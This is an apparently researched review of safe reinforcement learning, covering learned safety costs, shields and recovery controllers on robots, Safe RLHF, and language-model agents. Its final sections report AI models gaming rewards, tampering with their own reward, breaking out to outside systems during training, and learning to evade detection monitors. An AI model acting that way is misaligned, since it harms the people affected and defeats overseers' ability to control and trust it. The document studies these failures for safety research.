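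The winning network assigns a cost when the robot is next to a hazard. The researchers found it on one task and reused it on tasks with a different kind of obstacle, a box to push, or a car instead of the point robot. Both methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, finished with zero violations on all of these, though with somewhat less reward than before. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian finished with zero violations, because CPO never learned the task. A hand-tuned safety margin three times the normal size also produced zero violations, but it reduced reward much more.

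Neither method brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero, but the agents' violations now occurred in the margin around the hazard instead of inside it. At the ledge, this amounts to assigning a cost at "near" so that the robot makes its mistakes there and not on the lip.

AutoCost therefore supports learning the cost, since a trained network placed the margin better than a person did. It does not make training safer. The finished policies have no violations, but each generation of the search requires 100 complete training runs, and the program picks the best candidate by counting violations.

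### If the physics is known

Control engineers object that a learning agent should not have to learn what its designer can calculate. Suppose a cart can always brake at 2 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/4 metres to stop. A filter can block any action that would leave the cart too little room to stop. If the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre. At 1.3 metres from the ledge, driving on for 0.1 seconds would leave 1.1 metres, so the filter allows it. Driving on for another 0.1 seconds would leave only 0.9 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the cart stops 0.1 metres short of the ledge.

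Every action that the filter allows leaves the brake as a safe option for the next step, so the cart can never fall, whatever the policy proposes. A control barrier function generalises this idea. Here the function is

h = distance to the ledge − v²/4

and the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps h from falling below zero.

This argument is strong because the guarantee holds from the first training step, even for an untrained policy and in positions the cart has never visited. It requires no failures and no budget. A safety critic trained on recorded falls offers no such guarantee, because it may be wrong wherever it has little data.

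However, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the floor is wet and the brake slows the cart at only 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 2 metres to stop and goes over the edge at about 1.3 metres per second. The designer can keep the guarantee by planning for the weakest plausible brake, but the cart will then stop further from the edge on dry days.

The model takes one line for a cart, but nobody has an equally reliable model for a hand that manipulates a wet glass. He and colleagues describe a filter called ISSA that guarantees zero violations during learning but needs a perfect prediction of the next step. Another filter, ShieldNN, has a guarantee that applies only to a simple model of a steered vehicle. They add that designing a barrier function by hand takes considerable effort, and that programs that construct one automatically are either slow or limited to particular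 kinds of dynamics. Some researchers train a network to act as the barrier, but this again requires labelled safe and unsafe regions.

### Meeting the budget in every training episode

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the exact model with an approximate one whose error has a known bound. Their program samples many candidate dynamics models within that bound. Before each episode, it looks for the policy that earns the most reward under its best estimate of the dynamics while meeting a slightly reduced budget in every candidate. If at least one candidate is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy also meets the full budget in reality. Each episode's data narrow the range of candidates, so the agent can gradually act less cautiously.

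The policy must also visit enough states where the model's predictions are uncertain to improve the model. Once no safe policy can do this, the program stops exploring and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward.

They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, which is much stronger than a guarantee about only the final policy. The proof assumes that the designer knows the error bound and that at least one policy would stay below the budget by some margin under any dynamics within that bound. Without such prior knowledge, they say, safe exploration is generally an ill-posed problem.

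The theoretical requirements are severe. If the closest candidate differs from the truth by at most ζ, the program must reduce the budget by

ζ × √n × T² × C / σ

where n numbers describe the state, an episode lasts T steps, C is the highest cost per step and σ measures the random noise in the dynamics. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 200,000 × ζ. To give up no more than 5 of a budget of 25, the program needs a candidate within 0.000025 of the true dynamics everywhere. The number of candidates that makes such a match likely can be enormous. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge this and find that far fewer are enough in practice.

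In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method stayed within its cost budget in all five runs. A version that applied the budget only to the average model exceeded it on both tasks. The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The program learned first from recorded drives and then on the track. Over three runs, it earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost budget, while the average-model version had higher costs.

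Training on hardware within a budget is an important result, but the proof does not cover the ensemble of neural networks that the car used. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget limited its expected total per episode, so the car could touch the tyres and still count as "safe". Vignola and colleagues list safety at every step as future work, along with the need for manual resets.

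### Rules for one step, learning for the rest

A designer may know which single moves are unsafe without knowing how the world responds over many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) combines written rules about single moves with a learned critic. The agent drives through a simulated city by choosing options, which are ready-made multi-step manoeuvres such as "go up to the next intersection". A short program of rules gives the probability that each step is safe. For example, a step into a cell that contains a pedestrian is unsafe.

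The critic learns the probability that the agent can complete a whole option safely:

safety of option = E[safety of this step × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise the safety of the rest)]

An option of ten steps, each with a 0.99 chance of being safe, has a safety score of about 0.90. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's safety score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if the policy is equally likely to go up, which scores 0.1, or left, which scores 1, the shield reduces the chance of going up from 50 to 9 per cent. It rules out an option only if the score is zero.

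One of the two test maps shows why looking further ahead helps. At each step, the car has a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous action instead of the chosen one. A rule that looks one step ahead detects a pedestrian only when they are in the next cell, and braking then fails three times in ten. The option critic can turn the car away earlier, at the previous intersection. The ledge robot likewise has to act at "far" because braking at "near" is unreliable.

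Counting violations during training over ten runs, Ascari and colleagues report these reductions on that map:

| Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method with the same options | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Reward penalty with the same options | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Shield that checks one step ahead | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

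All these methods learned to complete the task almost perfectly, so the shielded agent did not avoid violations by standing still. On the larger map, training the critic alongside the policy led to 83 per cent fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, and training it beforehand led to almost none. The right-hand column is the better guide for a single task, because training the critic beforehand requires earlier driving experience.

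The experiment directly measures violations during training and shows that a learned forecast can prevent most of them. But the researchers assumed that the options already existed, the rules were correct and the sensors were noise-free. The critic had to learn only the longer-term consequences, in a grid world. A traditional shield with a complete model of the city could offer a stronger guarantee there.

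### Counting from the first step

Researchers would have to report cumulative violations from the first training step, alongside reward, to answer this question in general. On the larger city map, the shield that checked one step ahead would have ranked among the best methods by violation count alone, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. Researchers would also need to include violations that occur during the search for a cost, and to report violations per step as well as per episode, because early termination can lower the per-episode count.

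Even with complete figures, the choice between methods would depend on how long the robot will be used. Suppose one method causes 2,000 violations before it reaches the required reward and none afterwards, while another causes 500 before that point and then one every 100 episodes. The second method causes fewer violations in total until the robot has worked for 150,000 episodes after that point.

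## How much human work remains on physical robots?

A violation on a physical robot can also create work for people, who may have to lift the machine, replace a broken part or fetch an object that has rolled away. Safer exploration should reduce this work. But people also prepare the system before training, watch it while it runs and put things back after ordinary attempts, and a method that reduces rescues can increase this other work.

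### A robot that picks itself up

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur, a 7-kilogram four-legged robot, to walk on a real floor without any practice in simulation. With an earlier system that also used soft actor-critic, people had to reset the robot by hand more than a hundred times to teach it to walk on flat ground, because it left the training area or fell over.

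To keep the robot in its area, the program trains a separate policy for each direction of travel. At the start of each episode, it picks the direction that points toward the centre, so the backward policy can return the robot after the forward policy has moved it away. An episode ends early if the robot is near the boundary and heading toward it. The program treats this as a truncation, since the robot could have kept walking. After a fall, a hand-designed controller stands the robot up. This takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode.

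Ha and colleagues also wrote the safety limit by hand. The margin at each step is

min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

where pitch is the body's forward or backward tilt and roll is its sideways tilt. With 10 degrees of each, the margin is 5 degrees, and it turns negative once either tilt passes its limit. A critic learns to predict future margins, and a Lagrangian multiplier adjusts how much they count against the reward. The program therefore learned to forecast danger, but people defined it. (The critic adds up margins over time, so several level steps can offset a short, dangerous tilt.)

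On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forward and backward in about an hour and a half. Nobody had to intervene in two of the three runs, and in the third a person twice freed the robot from a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a memory-foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices. Training on these surfaces needed 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

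A run without manual resets can still include falls, because the robot stands up by itself. In simulations by Ha and colleagues, the agent with the tilt constraint fell about 40 times and one with no safety term fell more than 100 times. An agent with a well-chosen fixed penalty fell less often than either, but finding that penalty takes many trial runs, which is rarely feasible on hardware. Also in simulation, a scheduler that chose the walking direction cut the number of times the robot left its area by 90 to 95 per cent. On the real floor, this scheduler and the stand-up controller, both hand-written, probably reduced human work more than the safety constraint did.

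### Taking over before the fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent falls by pairing a learning policy with a recovery controller on the Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot. The recovery controller takes over when the body is lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilts by more than about 15 degrees, or moves or rolls sideways too fast. They derived these limits from a theory of when a robot can still catch its balance, then adjusted them while running a random policy on the real A1 until they prevented falls.

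The researchers chose not to use a safety critic, because a neural network may be wrong in states it has not seen. In their full method, the recovery controller hands back control only when an approximate physical model predicts that the learner will not soon need rescuing again. This took too much computation on the real robot, so the recovery controller kept control for one second instead. A controller tuned in simulation also worked better on hardware than a trained recovery network. Although the robot learned its gait in the real experiments, people engineered nearly everything that protected it.

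| Skill | Training time | Falls | Steps under the recovery controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to nearly 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Narrow walk | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps on two legs |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a blog post about the same experiments, reports four falls in the balancing task. It also says that the robot walks back to its starting position after each episode, so nobody has to carry it.

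These numbers are very low for a robot learning on real hardware, but they leave out some earlier failures. The balancing policy had already trained in simulation, where about 7 per cent of the 13,600 training episodes for that task, or nearly 1,000, ended in a fall. The numbers also exclude any falls while the researchers adjusted the limits. At the end of the balancing session, the recovery controller still supplied two-thirds of the actions, so the robot had not learned to balance without it.

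Yang and colleagues also tried Recovery RL on the narrow walk. Neither it nor their own method let the robot fall during the first 4,000 steps, but Recovery RL's backup controlled the robot for 75.6 per cent of those steps, compared with 6.8 per cent for the backup in their method. The robot can learn little about walking if another controller does most of the walking. Recovery RL's critic overestimated the danger of ordinary steps because it had trained in simulation on a policy that sought out failures. A critic trained on the learner's own behaviour might have been less cautious, but collecting that behaviour on the real robot would have risked falls.

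Hand-written limits can also be too cautious. In simulation, halving the permitted sideways speed and rolling rate on the narrow walk reduced average falls only from 335 to 275 and lowered the reward from 1,575 to 677.

### Failures that a robot cannot undo

A walking robot that falls can often stand up again, and an arm that misses a grasp can often try again. *FAR* (2026) describes a real xArm that adapts after a failed attempt to avoid repeating the mistake, which reduces the need for resets. But a person has to step in when a glass breaks or a ball rolls out of reach. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) call these intervention-requiring failures in *Failure-Aware RL* and try to prevent them while a robot arm improves a skill it has already learned from demonstrations.

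Before the robot starts practising, people supply recordings of successful attempts, of recoveries from near-failures and of failures. From the successes and failures, the program trains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change and what safety cost each step will incur. It trains a separate recovery policy to imitate the recoveries. During practice, the world model plays the task policy forward from the present moment and computes

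near-future cost = c₀ + γ × c₁ + γ² × c₂ + … + γᴴ × c_H

where c_k is the predicted cost k steps ahead and H is the horizon. If the sum exceeds the risk threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns.

Failures beyond the horizon add nothing to the sum, as with the receding-horizon critic of Ju and colleagues. The model also predicts only one future for each action, so at the ledge it may predict that braking at "near" stops the robot and leave out the one-in-five chance of a slide.

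When the recovery policy takes over, the program stores its action and trains the task policy on it with PPO. SafeExplorer leaves such steps out because they can mislead the update, but Li and colleagues argue that the substitution helps learning. They prove that it adds at least

(share of risky actions) × δ × (1 − failure rate of the recovery policy)

to the policy's improvement, minus a term that shrinks as the recovery policy gets better. Here δ is the amount by which safe actions outperform risky ones at the task itself. The proof assumes that δ is positive, which is reasonable if a collision ruins the attempt. It does not apply where the risky route earns more, and that is where reward and safety actually conflict.

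Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks, to measure such failures. The table gives the average number of failed episodes during a million training steps for the full method and for two versions with one part replaced:

| Task and failure | Full method | With a critic like Recovery RL's | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck; it leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
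| Hit a ball into a goal; it leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object; it hits a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object; the robot or object hits a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full method had 43.6 per cent fewer failures on average than Uni-O4, an existing method that fine-tunes a demonstrated skill without protection. Looking a few steps ahead helped most with the rolling ball. In the vase task, results varied more between runs than between versions of the method. Even the best result would be impractical on hardware, because it would require replacing a fragile object 3,393 times. Preparation for each task took 20 successful recordings, 120 scripted recoveries and between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded transitions containing failures, which the researchers produced by adding noise to the policy's actions.

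### What the 73 per cent measures

Li and colleagues ran their physical tests on a Franka arm. It had to push a supposedly fragile object to a target behind a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Each method trained for 50 episodes on each task. The researchers report 73.1 per cent fewer failures requiring intervention than with Uni-O4, and 11.3 per cent better performance.

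The paper counts "failure state-action pairs", which are time steps. The robot acted about five times a second, so a ball that stayed out of bounds for two seconds could count ten times. On the project page, Li and colleagues call the same totals the number of failures. The two descriptions agree if each failure ends its episode immediately. In that case, the unprotected method could have failed at most 150 times over the three tasks, and a 73.1 per cent reduction on each task would leave at most about 40 failures. If failures lasted several steps, the number of rescues may have fallen by a different percentage.

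The performance figure needs care too. These are the average returns before and after training on the real arm:

| Task | Uni-O4 | Failure-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball on turf | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The 11.3 per cent matches the average gain of Failure-Aware RL over its own starting return. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained 15 per cent. Failure-Aware RL finished higher on two of the three tasks, but it had also started higher on both, even though the two methods began with the same trained policy. On each task, the final difference between the methods is smaller than the reported spread in the results. The experiment is therefore evidence that Failure-Aware RL greatly reduces failures while performing about as well as Uni-O4.

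For every task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes operating the arm by remote control to record 40 to 80 trajectories for the three kinds of demonstration. This included deliberately steering the robot into failures. Someone presumably had to clear up after those failures too, and the 73.1 per cent figure doesn't include that work.

### When the stop does the damage

A robot has to stop safely whether a person or a program makes the decision. Cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall, because its feet aren't fixed to the ground and it must constantly adjust how they press down to stay upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, the stopping controller instead brings a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standing posture with its arms in a default position.

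This controller does not account for the robot's surroundings. In the test task, the G1 picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. In most unsafe stops, the legs stood still but the upper body hit something while moving to the default posture. Pressing the button was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and usually safe during steady walking.

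The researchers trained a network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed, in effect a safety critic for the stopping controller. They recorded states on the real robot, simulated a stop from each, and noted whether the robot ended up standing without a fall or collision. They then took more samples from the kinds of states the network misjudged.

On five new recordings from the real G1, the network correctly flagged as dangerous 94.1 per cent of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also flagged 30 per cent of those from which a stop would succeed. The correct answers came from simulated stops, so the test does not measure how often the physical robot would have stayed on its feet. In a separate simulation, raising the floor's friction lowered the detection of dangerous states from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. The controller brakes hard, and on a floor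 with too much grip the robot tips over its own feet.

These results are a reason not to base a training plan on pressing a stop button whenever something looks wrong, because the button may be least safe when the robot is busiest. An automatic monitor also saves little work if a person has to restart the robot after every false alarm. But the results are also a reason to keep a stop mechanism and test it thoroughly. A safety critic trained on the robot's own mistakes doesn't predict a person stepping into the robot's path or a communications failure, and either could happen at any moment.

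### Rules written after a collision

A language model can also turn a robot's mistake into a written rule. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a language model writes and revises the program that controls a robot. The robot learns by trial and error, but this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense because the model's parameters stay fixed. After a wheeled robot hit a cabinet, the model added a check for free space before every rotation of the base.

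This rule came from a single collision, and an engineer can read it, correct it or copy it to another robot. A safety critic usually needs many examples, and engineers can't inspect its network in the same way. But the collision had to happen first, and the rule covers only the cause that the agent identified, so a check before rotating won't stop the robot from driving straight into the cabinet. One example also can't show how often such rules prevent further accidents.

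The agent gets some warnings before the robot moves. Control software that the agent cannot change checks every command against the workspace and joint limits, and checks whether the robot would hit itself. If a command breaks a limit, the software rejects it and reports which limit, so the agent can try another movement.

RAX needed no demonstrations on its real robots, which removes the remote-control work that Li and colleagues required. An operator still has to arm the robot before it can move and can halt it immediately by disarming it. People also reset the scene between trials and rearrange objects when the agent asks for new layouts to test its program. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that every episode on a real robot costs operator time. (Xiao and colleagues' automatic resets remove part of that cost, but only after people have helped to build them.)

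### Preparation, rescue and attendance

The studies divide the work between people and machines as follows:

| Study | Who defined danger | Prepared beforehand | What was learned | Stops and rescues that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Designers, as tilt limits | Stand-up controller, choice of directions, overhead cable rig | Gaits and a forecast of tilt | Early ending at the boundary; up to 2 manual resets per run on flat ground, 20 to 30 on the harder surfaces |
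| Yang and colleagues | Designers, as limits on height, tilt and speed | Recovery controller, limits adjusted on the robot, some simulated practice | Gaits | Handover at the limits; help after a fall if needed |
| Li and colleagues | Researchers, as a failure rule for each task | Recordings of successes, recoveries and failures | World model, recovery policy and task policy | Handover above the risk threshold; repairs after the remaining failures |
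| *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* | Researchers, as falls, collisions and joint limits | Stopping controller, simulator, 40 real recordings | A forecast of whether a stop will succeed | Emergency stop |
| Huang and colleagues | Engineers for the fixed limits, the agent for added checks | Control software and its documentation | Task programs and their checks | Operator's switch, refused commands, manual scene resets |

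People did less rescuing in several of these studies, but much of the work moved to preparation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often others can reuse the preparation. Ha and colleagues used the same tilt limits on three surfaces, and Yang and colleagues protected three skills with one recovery controller. Falling is much the same danger across those surfaces and skills. Li and colleagues dealt with different dangers (a wall, a flower and the edge of a field), so they had to collect new recordings for each task.

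That variety is supposed to favour a learned safety cost, because a designer would otherwise have to write new rules each time. But the Franka's camera system already tracked the objects' positions, so a designer could have written a rule to keep the fragile object a few centimetres from the wall, perhaps in less time than it took to make the recordings. Comparing the learned method with such a rule would be a much harder test than comparing it with no protection.

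The recordings can still save more human time than they take to make. Uni-O4 also needs the successful demonstrations, so the only extra work is the 20 to 40 minutes spent recording recoveries and failures. If each rescue takes two minutes and the learned method prevents 73.1 per cent of them, it recovers that time once the unprotected robot would have needed about 14 to 27 rescues. That would be a high failure rate over 50 episodes, but a longer training run would reach the total more easily, and replacing one broken gripper could cost more than making all the recordings.

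Fewer resets do not automatically free the person who does them. If 25 resets during the 5.5 hours on the mattress took a minute each, the hands-on work came to 25 minutes, but somebody had to stay within reach for the whole session. Halving the resets would save about 12 minutes, and would save hours only if the person could leave the room or look after several robots at once.

A fair account would therefore record, for each skill a robot learns,

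human time = preparation / number of skills that reuse it + watching time / number of robots per person + call-outs × time per call-out

Preparation here includes writing and tuning limits, recording demonstrations and clearing up failures during that work. Suppose a protected robot needs 10 hours of preparation, then 90 minutes of watching and two one-minute call-outs per skill. If three skills share the preparation, each skill takes 292 minutes of human time. An unprotected robot that needs two hours of watching and 100 one-minute resets per skill takes 220 minutes. If ten skills share the preparation, the protected robot takes 152 minutes per skill. To compare the methods, researchers would have to record human time for a learned safety cost, a hand-written rule and plain supervision, on the same robot and over a series of new tasks, until each method reached the same performance.

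## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

A robot arm can damage only what it can reach, and its designer can usually name the worst outcomes in advance. A language-model agent produces text a fragment at a time and uses software tools to run programs, edit files or send messages. Developers also train these agents by reinforcement learning, so the agents explore.

### Harm that depends on the task

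In one respect, language models are a better case for a learned safety cost than most robots are, because the safety of their actions depends more on context. A fallen robot is in an unsafe state whatever its task, but deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for it and a disaster if the folder held the only copy of a company's accounts. A list of forbidden commands can't distinguish these cases. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that safety constraints are too complex and dependent on context to write down easily, and proposes learning them from data.

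*AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for testing tool-using agents, defines harm separately for each task. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state, a set of tools and a hidden judge that specifies which side effects are forbidden. A run counts as unsafe if the agent carries out or proposes a forbidden side effect. Proposals count because an action filter can stop every harmful command without making the agent less likely to issue them. The test records over-refusal separately, since an agent that refuses all work would otherwise look perfectly safe.

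Some of a language-model agent's actions affect systems that the designer doesn't control, and people can't always reverse them as they would put a block back on a table. For example, nobody can take back a message that a stranger has already read. The irreversible action may be a single command that looks like hundreds of harmless ones before it.

A language model that behaves well in conversation may still cause harm when given tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools, under identical prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them once they could act, and some agents devised multi-step ways around the limits. A cost model trained only on written answers may therefore miss much of the harm an agent can do.

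### Two questions for the annotator

For language models, the approach began with written answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to earn a high predicted score. A refusal to help with a crime is harmless but unhelpful, so a person who gives only one ranking has to decide whether harmlessness or helpfulness matters more.

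Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers once for each quality. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall ranking.

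The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a separate cost model. For each pair of answers, write C_w for the predicted cost of the more harmful one and C_l for that of the other. The labels s_w and s_l are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The training program minimises the average of

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w × C_w) − log σ(s_l × C_l)

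where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a score into a probability. The first term rewards the correct ranking, and the other two reward the correct sign.

Suppose the first answer is harmful and has a predicted cost of 1.2, while the second is harmless and has a predicted cost of −0.8. The ranking term is 0.13 and the two label terms are 0.26 and 0.37, for a total loss of 0.76. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the loss rises to 1.63 because the harmless answer now has a positive cost. The labels therefore fix zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful, which rankings alone cannot do. The rankings also matter, since training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

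Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost and used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the cost's weight relative to the reward. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero.

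### From 53 per cent to 2 per cent

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and put it through three rounds of training. In each round, they collected answers from the current model, had people judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they first searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added these to the training set.

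On a set of test prompts, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful. After three rounds, the figure was 2.45 per cent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Many of the test prompts were designed to provoke harm, so neither figure shows how often the model would give harmful answers in everyday use.

People supplied these verdicts, so the improvement can't simply come from the language model learning to exploit the cost model's errors. That could have happened, because the third round's cost model classified only 85.9 per cent of test answers correctly, down from 95.6 per cent in the first round. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors, as it did with the Blocker in Road Runner. Collecting fresh judgements in each round probably helped, because it let the researchers correct the cost model where the language model's answers had changed.

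It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the adjustable multiplier, because each round also added new prompts and data. Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the multiplier. GPT-4, another language model, judged the results.

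Dai and colleagues plot the average predicted cost and the multiplier during the first round of training, but not the share of answers that people would have judged harmful. This omission matters less than it would for a robot, because a harmful answer produced during training goes to a scoring program or an annotator, and nobody acts on it. The method can therefore learn from thousands of failures at little risk to outsiders. This is no longer true once the model's output is a command to a live system.

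### What later work changed

Much of the later work concerns the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method with a high-confidence guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, but still constrains average cost.

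Other researchers tried to reduce the computation needed for training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF requires training three large models: the reward model, the cost model and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method instead leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates an answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text.

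*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures harm with the original cost model, in the version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds. Reusing it saves the expense of new human judgements, but it learned from the answers of a small model from 2023, and it scores one answer at a time.

### From answers to actions

For a single answer, the cost model can judge the whole episode, so it has little need to predict later harm. An agent that makes 200 tool calls may do nothing objectionable until the last one, so it needs a safety critic to predict the harm from the earlier calls. But even with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a harm that is certain to occur 200 calls later has a predicted cost of only 0.13.

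*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learning scheme much like Safe RLHF's to a robot's actions. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model practises inside a learned world model, so violations during practice cause no physical damage.

The program samples several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's reward and cost separately with the group's averages. It then combines the two results using an adjustable multiplier. Combining reward and cost first could cancel the multiplier's effect. Suppose four attempts all succeed but one hits an obstacle. If the program subtracted the multiplied cost from the reward and then divided by the spread of the scores, doubling the multiplier would double both the differences and the spread, leaving the update unchanged. When the program rescales the cost first, doubling the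 multiplier doubles the cost's influence on the update.

A software agent could practise in a similar way with simulated tools, but the simulation would have to predict how websites, servers and people respond. Neither SafeDojo nor Safe RLHF tests this, so neither shows how often a software agent would attempt something harmful while learning.

Some evidence suggests that such an agent might exploit a flawed score. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a model that piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its assignment and tried to tamper with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to the same degree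 before that training.

This controlled comparison suggests that scoring errors can have consequences far beyond the tasks where they occur. It concerned rewards rather than safety costs, but an agent can exploit errors in either.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing or training. Both companies responded by stopping some of their work.

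Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the sets of tasks on which models are trained, along with their tools and scoring rules, for several weeks. The company had built a classifier for its safety tests, designed to detect attempts to break out. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to the training environments before restarting most of them. At the end of August, some were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated classifier.

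Anthropic modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns an extra reward of 10, and each detection carries a penalty of 50. If the classifier detects the shortcut 90 per cent of the time, taking it lowers the total reward by 35 on average. If the model learns to disguise the shortcut so that the classifier detects it only 10 per cent of the time, taking it raises the total reward by 5 on average. A penalty based on a detector can therefore teach the model to avoid detection instead of harm, and any learned safety cost that also serves as an alarm has this weakness.

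After an incident in July, OpenAI paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. After a second incident in September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

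OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, so they browse stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until the company's other safeguards justify wider access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the documentation would be reviewed by several senior managers, any of whom could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

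The same guidelines include something close to a learned safety cost. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends adjusting the programs that score a model's work to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. These programs should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning.

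Sceptics of learned costs can point out that when the risk became serious, both companies relied on people and fixed limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says fairly directly that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's trained dispositions to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation during training.

But fixed limits had also failed. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment, which someone had set up wrongly. Its human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In OpenAI's September incident, an automated monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The reviewer responded quickly,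 but an agent issuing a command every two seconds would have issued up to 540 by then.

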